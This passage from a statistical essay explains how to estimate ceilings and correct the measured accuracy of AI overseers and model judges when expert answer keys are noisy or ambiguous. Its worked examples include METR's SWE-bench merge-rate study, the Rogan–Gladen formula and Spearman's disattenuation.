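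They then made the simulation more realistic by giving the annotators different thresholds for a positive label, making them more consistent, withholding from the model some of the information that the annotators used, and adding randomness to the model's answers. The model still beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. The model lacked information in all eight exceptions, and its answers were also partly random in seven of them. Disagreement over the threshold widened the model's lead, because the model learned a compromise closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

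This also suggests why the idea has lasted. Older classifiers tended to score below the rate of human agreement simply because they lacked much of the information that people use. Similarly, non-expert overseers who score just below the rate at which experts agree may have reached the highest possible score, or they may not know enough to do better.

#### From agreement to a ceiling

For two-option items, researchers can work backwards from agreement between experts to a ceiling. Let *p* be the chance that an expert gives the more common answer to an item. For a second, independent expert, *q* in the match-rate formula equals *p*, so:

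agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Physicians agreed on 77.5% of HealthBench cases, which implies that *p* is about 0.87. A perfect overseer would therefore match one physician's verdict about 87% of the time, nearly 10 percentage points more often than a second physician would. The calculation works whether physicians disagree because cases are ambiguous or because they make mistakes on clear ones, since in both situations *p* is the chance that the key contains the answer a perfect overseer would give.

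However, the formula assumes that *p* is the same for every item. Suppose instead that physicians are unanimous on 55% of cases and evenly split on the other 45%. They still agree 77.5% of the time (55% plus half of 45%), but an overseer who always gives the most common answer now scores only 77.5%. Every other mixture falls between these extremes, so an agreement rate of 77.5% implies a ceiling between 77.5% and 87%.

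Expert agreement is therefore the correct ceiling only when experts split evenly on every contested item and the overseer can't tell how the key-writer would read each one. Otherwise it is too low. The formula gives a ceiling that is too high. In the 100-item example, where experts agree 85.4% of the time, it gives 92% when the correct figure is 87%.

#### Comparing like with like

People also claim too readily that a model judge has surpassed the experts. They often compare the judge with the average of several experts, but compare each expert with one other expert at a time. An average is less noisy than one person's answer, so the judge gets an easier test.

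*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters whether a model is compared with one person or with the average of several. Three people and five language models rated answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On task quality, the most objective criterion, the correlation between a model and a single person was 0.418, lower than the 0.474 between one person and another. The models' correlation with the average of the three people was 0.519, which made them seem better than human. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend setting one person aside and comparing both that person and the model with the average of the others.

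*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares a model judge's correlation with the consensus of 16 experts to the correlations between pairs of those experts. Because the judge's figure is higher, the paper concludes that the judge follows expert opinion more consistently than individual experts follow one another. The comparison is unequal, since each expert might also have correlated more strongly with the average of the other 15.

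Even in a fair comparison, a model judge can still agree with experts more than they agree with each other. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own research product, the average kappa was 0.59 between the judge and an expert and 0.48 between two experts. Richie and colleagues' simulations show that a judge could do this just by being more consistent than the experts. The evaluation sensibly does not conclude that the judge is good enough, and it notes that one of its tests gets easier to pass the more the experts disagree.

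*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether language models abandon correct positions when users argue against them, draws a stronger conclusion. Two people agreed on whether a model had given in with a kappa of 0.395, and a model judge agreed with them with a kappa of 0.405 to 0.469. The paper takes this to suggest that the main source of error is ambiguous labels rather than a systematic failure of the judge. But the judge and the people would also produce figures like these if they made different mistakes at similar rates. The figures also come from only 30 items, and by a rough calculation, chance alone could move a kappa by 0.3 in either direction in a sample that small.

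Agreement among model judges can't replace agreement among experts. On linguistic acceptability, the models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested agreed with one another about as closely as the people did (0.356 against 0.357), but their agreement with the people was only 0.207. A ceiling calculated from the models' agreement would measure how well the models predict one another.

Some studies also use "human ceiling" to mean how well people perform. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 practitioners to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different users. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. The paper calls this the practical human ceiling, and its model judge exceeded it on the half of cases it answered. Because the answer key consists of real outcomes, not expert opinions, the practitioners' low accuracy doesn't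 limit anyone else's score.

### Estimating a ceiling from a few ratings

To calculate the ceiling for a key written by a single expert, researchers need to know what share of all experts would give the most common answer to each item. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) defines the unavoidable error on an item as 1 minus that share, and the unavoidable error for the dataset as the average over all items. The share is hard to estimate because researchers usually have only two or three ratings per item.

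The obvious estimate is the share of the available ratings that went to the most popular answer. This is too high when there are few ratings. Suppose experts would split evenly between two answers on an item, and three of them rate it. The vote can only be 3–0 or 2–1, so the most popular answer gets at least two-thirds of the ratings, and on average it gets 75%. The next table applies this method to the 100-item example.

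| Ratings per item | Estimated top share, 60/40 items | Estimated top share, 50/50 items | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 76% | 75% | 92.7% |
| 5 | 70% | 69% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 62% | 89.2% |
| Unlimited | 60% | 50% | 87.0% |

Collecting more items doesn't remove the error, because it goes in the same direction on every contested item. An overseer who scored 86% would be 1 point below the true ceiling but appear almost 7 points below it.

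The average agreement between pairs of experts doesn't have this bias, even with only two ratings per item, so calculating the range of possible ceilings from the agreement rate is safer for two-option items. In the example, agreement of 85.4% gives a range from 85.4% to 92.1%. The estimate from two or three ratings, 92.7%, is higher than any mixture of items with that agreement rate could produce.

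Inoshita shows with real data how much the choice of method can matter. The main dataset, GoEmotions, has an average of 3.41 annotators per text. With emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimated unavoidable error was 25.8% using the raw shares and 39.1% after a correction for small samples. A widely used classifier had an error of 38.8%, which is 13 points above the first estimate but slightly below the second, supposedly the lowest error possible.

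Inoshita also split the annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the classifier, so that the same accidental votes would not affect both numbers. Estimates of the unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. Inoshita treats a result above 100% as a sign of a faulty estimate, not as proof of superhuman performance. The only conclusion that held up in every check was that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable.

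One of Inoshita's methods is meant to remove annotators' slips, and it lowers the raw estimate of unavoidable error from 25.8% to 19.7%. The raw estimate is more useful when the key comes from the same kind of annotators, because the key then contains the same kind of slips, which limit an overseer's score just as ambiguity does. The lower estimate is more useful for judging how much of the disagreement is real, or for predicting the highest possible score after experts have checked the key more carefully.

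When each item has several ratings, researchers can also measure the overseer's accuracy on only the items where the raters were unanimous. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within the limits a user has set. Five people judged 100 records of agents' actions, and a model judge matched 67 of their 68 unanimous verdicts. The judge reported a violation in nine cases where the majority did not, but in eight of these, one or two people had also seen a violation. These results make it less likely that the judge has a serious weakness on clear cases. However, 57 of the 68 unanimous verdicts were violations, so only 11 tested whether the judge could recognise acceptable behaviour. Keeping only unanimous items also tends to remove those that are hard but unambiguous, where an overseer is most likely to make real mistakes.

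In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, votes and direct ratings of the key can give different answers. A filter had kept only the questions on which every earlier reader agreed with the key, so an estimate from those readers' votes would have put the ceiling at 100%. The debaters, who had read the story closely and argued about the answer, thought that 13% of the keys were arguable or wrong. Their ratings are closer to measuring whether an answer is the only defensible one, while votes measure how predictable it is. Predictability limits measured accuracy, but the filter exaggerates it here. The true ceiling probably lies between 92.5% and 100%.

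The range of possible ceilings, from 92.5% to 98%, matters a lot for a score of 84%. Judges in the debates were 8.5 points short of the lower ceiling and 14 points short of the higher one. The range matters much less for weaker overseers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies, before and after reading a debate between two AI systems. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

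Some of their items could be disputed. One asks whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s focused on exploratory research or on limiting an existing market. The keyed answer is the latter, although the US government was still funding the development of its own supersonic airliner when the decade began. But even if a fifth of the items were ambiguous and perfect judges matched the key on only half of those, the ceiling would be 90%, and people's accuracy after the debate would still be 32 points below it.

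## Can measured accuracy simply be divided by the ceiling?

Dividing measured accuracy by the estimated ceiling can overstate an overseer's skill, and the ceiling alone isn't enough to determine by how much. In the debate experiment by Michael and colleagues, though, the result is close to what a more careful method gives: dividing the judges' 84% by the estimated ceiling of 92.5% gives a corrected accuracy of 90.8%.

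### METR's study of AI-written code

The main real-world use of this correction is in a March 2026 study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The study concerns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a change to the code, called a patch, and an automated grader tests it. METR wanted to know how often a project's own maintainers would accept, or *merge*, the patches that pass. The grader is the overseer, and the maintainers are the experts.

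METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing who or what had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. The main analysis counts every patch that failed the tests as rejected. This seems reasonable, because maintainers reviewed 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found an acceptable one for only one issue.

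Since maintainers' decisions are noisy, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged for the same set of issues. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would score 50%. The grader's figures didn't change, because every human patch passes its tests.

The models' average pass rate on the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than their merge rate before the division and 24.2 points higher after it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, a figure the division raised to 33%.

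The division also weakened another of METR's findings. In the raw data, merge rates rose 15.5 points per year more slowly than test scores from one model to the next, with a standard error of 4.6. Dividing by 68% makes the merge-rate trend steeper and reduces the difference to 9.6 points per year, with a standard error of 5.5, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

#### What the 68% contains

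The baseline probably measures more than ambiguity. The maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches, and several factors besides reasonable disagreement among competent reviewers probably contributed.

The maintainers reviewed the patches without some of their usual tools, because METR had uploaded each patch to an old copy of the project where the automatic checks for style and errors no longer ran. METR told them that the patches had passed tests, but a reviewer who can't run the checks may still ask for changes as a precaution.

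Standards may also have changed since the projects merged the human patches, so a maintainer who now rejects code that was fine several years ago may be applying a new rule correctly. Some original decisions could have been mistakes.

The reviewers may have been strict. METR paid them a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews as high quality, which could encourage fault-finding. On average they judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they put about 85% of these patches at 80% or more. METR takes this to suggest that the last step is partly subjective. When it counted any patch with at least 80% progress as a success, the raw gap was 23.8 points, about the same as the gap in merge decisions after division.

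Some human patches may have been hard to judge out of context. In a discussion of faults in coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that contributors and maintainers often settle what a patch should do through long exchanges, so the issue description, the merged code and the tests don't always match. A maintainer who knows only the description could reasonably reject code that the original discussion had justified.

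The opposite effect is also possible, because the human patches are already part of each project's history and a maintainer who recognised one might have been more willing to accept it.

How much these causes matter depends on what the corrected score is meant to measure. If missing tools make maintainers reject good human and AI patches equally often, dividing by the baseline rightly removes the effect. But if maintainers rejected some human patches for genuine defects, dividing by the baseline raises the AI score too much, because it treats rejections for those defects as errors. Suppose that 12% of the human patches were unacceptable by today's standards and the maintainers rejected all of them. They would then have accepted 68 of every 88 good patches, or 77%. Dividing a raw merge rate of 34% by 77% gives 44%, whereas dividing it by the original 68% baseline gives 50%.

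METR labels its scores as percentages of the human baseline, and that is the safest way to read them. A score of 50% means that maintainers merged the model's patches half as often as human-written ones, not that half of the model's patches are good.

#### How uncertain the baseline is

METR acknowledges that its confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. With 47 patches, an observed rate of 68% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 55% to 81%. Dividing a raw merge rate of 34% by the baseline could therefore give anything from 42% to 62%. Even this range is too narrow if maintainers differ in strictness, because only four made all the decisions.

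The average gap between the tests and the maintainers would be about 30 points with a baseline of 81% and about 16 with a baseline of 55%. By a rough calculation, including the uncertainty in the baseline raises the standard error of the 24.2-point gap from 2.7 points to more than 4. To estimate the baseline to within 5 points, METR would have needed reviews of about 330 human patches.

The main finding still holds, because the gap would disappear only if the true baseline were about 39%, meaning that maintainers would normally reject three-fifths of the patches their own projects had merged. The size of the gap is much less certain, especially for individual projects. After normalisation it was 18.3 points for scikit-learn and 43.1 for pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, so we can't separate the project's standards from that person's.

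### When division gives the right answer

If no keys are wrong, measured accuracy is (1 − *u*)*V*₁ + *uV*₂*s*, where *u* is the share of ambiguous items, *s* is the match rate, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the overseer's accuracy on clear and ambiguous items.

An overseer who makes no mistakes has *V*₁ = *V*₂ = 1, so:

ceiling = (1 − *u*) + *us*

If the overseer's defensible-answer accuracy is the same on both kinds of item (*V*₁ = *V*₂ = *V*), measured accuracy equals *V* times the ceiling, so dividing by the ceiling recovers *V*.

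If *V*₁ and *V*₂ differ, division gives too little weight to ambiguous items. They should count for a share *u* of the result, but they count for only *us* / (1 − *u* + *us*). When 20% of items are ambiguous and the match rate is 0.5, the ambiguous items count for 11% of the result instead of 20%. The next table uses those values for three overseers who all give defensible answers to 90% of the items.

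| Accuracy on clear items | Accuracy on ambiguous items | Measured accuracy | After dividing by 90% | True defensible-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 90.0% | 90% |
| 95% | 70% | 83% | 92.2% | 90% |
| 87.5% | 100% | 80% | 88.9% | 90% |

The overseer in the second row gives indefensible answers to 30% of the ambiguous items, and division hides some of these mistakes. This pattern seems likely whenever vague instructions confuse people as well as allowing more than one good answer. The error is:

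divided score − true accuracy = (*V*₁ − *V*₂) × *u*(1 − *u*)(1 − *s*) / (1 − *u* + *us*)

The error is small when ambiguity is modest, but it grows quickly when more items are ambiguous and the overseer handles them badly. If 40% of items are ambiguous, and the overseer is right on 95% of the clear ones but only 50% of the ambiguous ones, measured accuracy is 67% and the ceiling is 80%. Dividing 67% by 80% gives 84%, but the overseer's true accuracy is 77%.

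Division also requires the right match rate for the particular overseer. In an earlier example, an overseer with 90% accuracy usually shared the expert's preferred reading and scored 88.3%. Dividing this score by 90%, the ceiling for a match rate of 0.5, gives 98%. The 8 extra points come entirely from the overseer's tendency to share the expert's preferred reading. A perfect overseer who always chose the expert's reading would get 111%.

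A corrected score above 100% at least reveals that the ceiling is too low for that overseer. The 98% gives no such warning.

### The problem with guessing

A judge in the debate experiment who flipped a coin would score 50%, since each question has two options. Dividing by the ceiling raises this to 54%, which makes random guessing appear better than chance.

Dividing by the ceiling wrongly scales up points that come from luck along with the rest of the score. It sets the no-skill baseline at zero, but on two-option questions the baseline should be 50%, because that is a coin-flipper's expected score however flawed the answer key is.

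An explicit model of the key avoids this. The debaters' ratings imply that about 87% of the keys were sound, 10% were arguable and 3% were wrong. Let *v* be the judge's accuracy on questions with one right answer. On a sound key, the judge earns a point with probability *v*. On an arguable one, assume that the chance is 50% for everybody. On a wrong key, only a judge who picks the wrong answer earns the point, so the chance is 1 − *v*. Adding these together:

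measured accuracy = 0.87*v* + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.03(1 − *v*) = 0.84*v* + 0.08

Subtracting 0.08 from a measured score and dividing the result by 0.84 gives the corrected score. A coin-flipper's 50% stays at 50%. The debate judges' 84% becomes 90.5%, very near the 90.8% from simple division. The two methods give similar results near the top of the scale and differ more as scores approach chance.

| Measured accuracy | Divided by 92.5% | Corrected with the model |
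|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.1% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| 70% | 75.7% | 73.8% |
| 84% | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| 92% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

Dividing by the ceiling therefore does the most harm in studies of weak overseers, where researchers most need to know whether a method works at all. The problem is smaller when questions have more options. With four options and the same ceiling, division raises a guesser's accuracy from 25% to only 27%.

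The model's result still depends on how judges handle the arguable questions. If the debate judges could guess the question writer's intended answer 80% of the time instead of 50%, measured accuracy would be 0.84*v* + 0.11, and their corrected accuracy would be about 87%. This version doesn't apply to a coin-flipper, who has no way of inferring what the writer intended, so the chance of matching an arguable key depends on both the overseer and the key.

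The 84% is also subject to sampling error because it comes from only 154 debates. If the debates were independent, its 95% interval would be about 6 points either way. Dividing by 0.84 widens this to about 7 points, so the corrected score could be anywhere from roughly 84% to 97%, even if the model of the key were exactly right.

### Correcting for misclassified labels

The same reasoning works whenever scoring sometimes gives credit to wrong answers or denies it to right ones. Let *v* be the true share of right answers. Let *a* be the chance that a right answer earns credit, and *b* the chance that a wrong answer does. A share *v* of the answers earns credit at rate *a*, and the remaining share, 1 − *v*, earns it at rate *b*:

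measured accuracy = *av* + *b*(1 − *v*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*v*

Solving for *v* gives:

*v* = (measured accuracy − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

For the debates, *a* is 0.92 and *b* is 0.08. Simple division is the special case where *b* is zero, meaning wrong answers never earn credit.

That assumption is much easier to defend for METR's study than for two-option questions, since a careless patch is unlikely to get past a maintainer by luck. It may still not be quite true, because for one of the 27 issues, maintainers accepted a patch that had failed the tests. METR counts this as an error by the automated grader, but the maintainer could have been wrong instead.

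Maintainers merged about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests. Dividing by the ceiling raises this to 58%. If maintainers accept 4% of bad patches, the corrected figure is 55%. If they accept 10%, it is 51%. The higher rate is possible because bad patches that pass tests are probably harder to spot. METR couldn't measure *b* because it had no set of patches known to be bad.

Epidemiologists know the formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. They used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The chance that the test detects an infected person is its *sensitivity*, which corresponds to *a*. The chance that it clears a healthy person is its *specificity*, which corresponds to 1 − *b*. In their terms:

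true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator measures how well the scoring separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for perfect scoring and 0 for scoring that does not depend on the answers. The smaller the denominator, the more the correction magnifies every error in its inputs. The denominator for the debates is 0.84, so an error of 1 point in measured accuracy becomes 1.2 points after correction. If it were 0.14, the same error would become 7 points.

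Researchers usually have to estimate *a* and *b* too. Suppose they measure accuracy on *n* items, estimate *a* from *n*₁ answers known to be right, and estimate *b* from *n*₀ answers known to be wrong. Writing *M* for measured accuracy, the variance of the corrected score is approximately:

[ *M*(1 − *M*)/*n* + *v*²*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *v*)²*b*(1 − *b*)/*n*₀ ] / (*a* − *b*)²

Collecting more overseer judgments reduces only the first term. In METR's case, *n*₁ is 47, the number of human patches, and *b* is assumed to be zero. For a single model with a merge rate of 34% on 95 issues, the formula gives a 95% interval of about 33% to 67% around the corrected score of 50%. Ignoring uncertainty in the baseline narrows this to 36% to 64%. Averaging over several models shrinks the first term but not the second, so uncertainty in the baseline matters more for METR's overall gap than for any one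 model's score.

#### Its use for model judges

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) applies the same formula to language models that grade other models' answers. It recommends having people label a small *calibration set* that the model judge also grades. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which the formula uses to correct the judge's results on a much larger set of unlabelled answers.

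For example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It will report an accuracy of 60% for a model that is right half the time, and 84% for one that is right 90% of the time. The judge overestimates accuracy for any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates it for any model above that.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where users see two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. They estimated how often each of six models wins, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and people's votes on 10% of the comparisons for calibration. The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six, but the 95% intervals were wide, averaging 18 to 27 points. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough on this benchmark for the method to beat simply averaging the same number of human votes.

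Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found even wider intervals with smaller samples. They used three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair and human labels for a tenth of them. The judges were poor at telling the preferred answers from the others, so the denominators in the Rogan–Gladen formula were only 0.14 to 0.46. The formula's 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide, which barely narrows down a win rate that has to lie between 0 and 100%.

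An alternative called *prediction-powered inference* measures how far the judge's average verdict is from the average human label in the calibration set, and adjusts the judge's overall score by that amount. A refined version, which relies less on the judge when its verdicts are poor, produced intervals of 27 to 30 points. These were about a third as wide, and they contained the true rate about as often as they should.

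The Rogan–Gladen formula has one advantage over this method. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate when the calibration set and the main set have different shares of right answers, provided the judge's two error rates are the same in both. This would matter in an oversight study where experts recheck only the hardest items.

The error rates often differ between models, though. Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known keys in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single pair of error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was far worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (a denominator of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38).

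Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but left an interval from 63 points behind to 53 points ahead. The refined version of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, about three times the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator for each model, and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

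The same risk arises when researchers correct several overseers' scores with one ceiling. If a British clinician loses credit because the answer keys assume American practice, dividing every overseer's score by the same number leaves that disadvantage in place. METR makes a similar assumption in its study when it applies a baseline from human patches to the work of five models. Maintainers might be less likely to accept a sound patch if its style is unfamiliar.

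### What these corrections treat as true

All of these methods need some correct labels. Lee and colleagues treat human evaluation as the ground truth and assume that people either agree or have a set procedure for resolving disagreement. They add that where preferences are subjective, the target may have to be a distribution of human judgments instead of a single truth. Chen and colleagues also define the true answer as the human label. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects a model judge differently, by combining many of its verdicts with a few from an expensive "oracle", such as a human expert.

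This is reasonable if the aim is to predict what people will say. A win rate on Chatbot Arena, for example, is by definition a share of votes. But an oversight researcher who worries that the expert's answers are ambiguous or wrong can't use those answers to measure the overseer's errors.

A worked example shows what happens. A model gets 80 of 100 two-option questions right, and a flawless judge grades its answers. The human expert who provides the calibration labels misjudges 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones:

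| | Expert marks right | Expert marks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right answers, all accepted by the judge | 72 | 8 |
| 20 wrong answers, all rejected by the judge | 2 | 18 |

The judge accepts 72 of the 74 answers that the expert marks right, so its sensitivity appears to be 97%. It also accepts 8 of the 26 that the expert marks wrong, so its specificity appears to be 69%. The judge's raw estimate that 80% of the answers are right is correct, but the Rogan–Gladen formula lowers it to 74%, the share that the expert marked right.

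Prediction-powered inference gives the same 74%, because it also adjusts the judge's average to match the expert's. Collecting more labels from this expert would make the estimate more precise without correcting its error.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai et al., 2026) is an exception. Its main analysis also treats human labels as correct, but an appendix applies the same inversion to them. If the expert marks 74% of the answers right, and is known to accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the true share of right answers is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 80%. To learn those two rates, researchers need a further set of answers that they have checked by a better process, such as having several experts discuss each one.

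Choi and colleagues point out that without that set, one noisy label per answer is generally not enough to determine the true accuracy. In the debate experiment, if the key and the judges make independent mistakes on two-option questions, a measured accuracy of 84% could come from judges who are right 84% of the time and a perfect key, from perfect judges and a key that is right 84% of the time, or from anything in between. Only the debaters' ratings of the key narrow down these possibilities.

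Correcting a judge's error rates this way also assumes that, given the true answer, the judge's mistakes are independent of the expert's. They may not be, as with the dentist and the AI system that both look at the same X-ray. The answer key was wrong on only 3% of the debate questions. But if the judges shared the misconception behind every wrong key, and so had wrong answers marked correct, their accuracy on questions with one right answer would be 84.4%, instead of the 90.5% given by the model that assumes independence.

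## Does the psychometric correction for unreliable scores carry over?

Psychologists' standard correction for unreliable test scores needs only two or more experts' scores for the same items, not a set of verified answers. Because it corrects correlations, it suits overseers who give graded scores, such as marks out of 10 for an essay, better than overseers who choose between options.

The correction comes from *classical test theory*, which treats an observed score as a true score plus an error:

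*X* = *T* + *E*

If *X* is one expert's mark for an essay, the true score *T* is the average mark it would get from all the experts who might have marked it. The error *E* is the difference between this expert's mark and that average. The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and are unrelated both to the true scores and to anyone else's errors. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in marks that comes from true scores:

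reliability = Var(*T*) / Var(*X*)

Nobody can observe *T*, but researchers can estimate reliability. If two experts mark the same essays independently and make errors of similar size, their marks have only the true scores in common, so the correlation between the two sets of marks equals the reliability.

### Spearman's correction

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much unreliability weakens a correlation. Let *Y* be the overseer's mark. A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the expert's errors are unrelated to the overseer's marks, they add nothing to the covariance on average. But they do increase the spread of the expert's marks. As *Accounting for Experimental Noise* explains in a derivation for biological measurements, errors cancel in the numerator but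 not in the denominator. So:

Corr(*X*, *Y*) = Cov(*T*, *Y*) / (SD(*X*) × SD(*Y*)) = Corr(*T*, *Y*) × √reliability

Rearranging this gives the correction, known as *disattenuation*:

Corr(*T*, *Y*) = observed correlation / √reliability

Suppose an overseer and an expert mark the same 100 essays and their marks correlate 0.60. A second expert's marks correlate 0.64 with the first expert's. The correction divides 0.60 by the square root of 0.64, which gives 0.60 / 0.8 = 0.75. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an early textbook that derives the formula, states that adding more observations (here, essays) does not reduce the gap between the uncorrected and corrected correlations.

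The formula also gives a ceiling, since an overseer who knew every true score would correlate 0.80 with one expert. This is higher than the 0.64 correlation between two experts. Dividing the observed correlation by 0.64 instead of its square root, 0.80, would give 0.94, which is far too high. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) reports how closely AI models match the average of four human raters as a percentage of a "human ceiling". Such a percentage is equivalent to Spearman's correction only if the ceiling is the square root of the averaged ratings' reliability.

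Spearman's full formula divides by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the overseer's own reliability is 0.70, the two-sided correction gives 0.60 / √(0.64 × 0.70), or 0.90. This estimates how well the overseer would do if we averaged many independent attempts at each essay.

The one-sided figure, 0.75, is usually the right one for studies of overseers. An overseer who gives the same essay 5 in the morning and 8 in the afternoon is worse for being inconsistent, and the two-sided correction removes the effect of that inconsistency from the result. That correction makes sense only if someone plans to average many attempts, as a laboratory might with a cheap model judge.

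*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how psychological scales correlate in people and in language models. It also corrects only the human side, but it gives a different reason, which is that the models have no equivalent of this kind of measurement error.

### Averaging several experts

Averaging the marks of *k* experts leaves the true scores alone and divides the error variance by *k*. With single-expert reliability *r*, the reliability of the average is:

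*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. For three experts with a reliability of 0.64 each, it gives a combined reliability of 1.92 / 2.28, or 0.84. The table shows results for an overseer whose correlation with the true scores is 0.75.

| Experts averaged | Reliability | Expected raw correlation | Added by the correction |
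|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

The correction has to use the reliability of the scores that went into the correlation. If researchers compare the overseer with the average of three experts but correct with the reliability of a single expert, they get 0.69 / 0.8 = 0.86 instead of 0.75.

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared its model judges with the average of three raters because individual raters' reliability was only 0.49 to 0.55. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging raises reliability to between 0.74 and 0.78. This increases the highest correlation a judge could be expected to reach from about 0.7 to nearly 0.9.

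### Ambiguity breaks the assumptions

Classical test theory was built for errors that vary from day to day, such as those caused by a moment's inattention. An expert's choice of reading usually stays the same. For example, an expert who thinks a legal answer is worthless without the right citation will probably still think so tomorrow.

Whether such a preference counts as error depends on how researchers estimate reliability. Suppose the first expert marks the essays again a month later, and the two sets of marks correlate 0.90. Using 0.90 as the reliability corrects the overseer's 0.60 to 0.63, which estimates how well the overseer tracks this expert, preferences included. Using the 0.64 between experts corrects it to 0.75, which estimates how well the overseer tracks the average of all experts. Neither figure estimates how often the overseer's marks are defensible.

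The average of all experts may not be defensible either. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 language models mark the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The examiners' chance-corrected agreement was 0.75 on the ten answers to two of the questions and −0.34 on the five answers to the third.

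The official marking rules don't cover answers that reach the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law. On three such answers, two examiners gave marks of 6 to 8 and the third gave 1 or 2. Classical test theory would put the true score at about 5, a mark that none of them gave. The correction also can't be calculated for this question alone, because it would require taking the square root of a negative number.

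Pooling all 15 answers gives agreement of 0.36. If we treat this as the reliability, the correction divides every overseer's correlation by its square root, 0.6. This leaves an overseer who agrees with the third examiner at the same disadvantage, just as dividing every score by one ceiling does. Fifteen answers are too few to establish how common such splits are, but they show that a low reliability can reflect them.

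#### When the overseer shares the expert's reading

Of the 26 models, 22 gave the disputed answers marks in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the third examiner's reading. This breaks the assumption that the expert's errors are unrelated to the overseer's marks. If the reference comes from an examiner in the majority, most of the models share that examiner's deviation from the average.

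A worked example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 64% of the variation in an expert's marks comes from true scores, 20% from the expert's consistent personal reading and 16% from slips. Two overseers' marks each correlate 0.60 with the true scores. The first overseer's marks are uncorrelated with the expert's personal reading, while the second's correlate 0.50 with it.

| | First overseer | Second overseer |
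|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true scores | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Contribution from true scores (0.60 × √0.64) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Contribution from the shared reading | 0 | 0.22 (0.50 × √0.20) |
| Observed correlation | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Corrected correlation | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The correction recovers the first overseer's true correlation exactly. The second overseer's raw correlation was already too high, and the correction raises it further.

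#### Items without a single true score

Ambiguity causes a more basic problem when the answers are categories. Suppose half of experts say that a story's message is literal and half say that it is ironic. If we code the answers as 0 and 1, the true score is 0.5, which no expert could give as an answer. With four unordered options, any numerical coding is also arbitrary.

Errors on yes-or-no items are also always related to the true answer, because a mistake on a true "yes" can only lower the score and a mistake on a true "no" can only raise it. The Rogan–Gladen formula avoids this problem by using a separate error rate for each category.

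### Corrected correlations above 1

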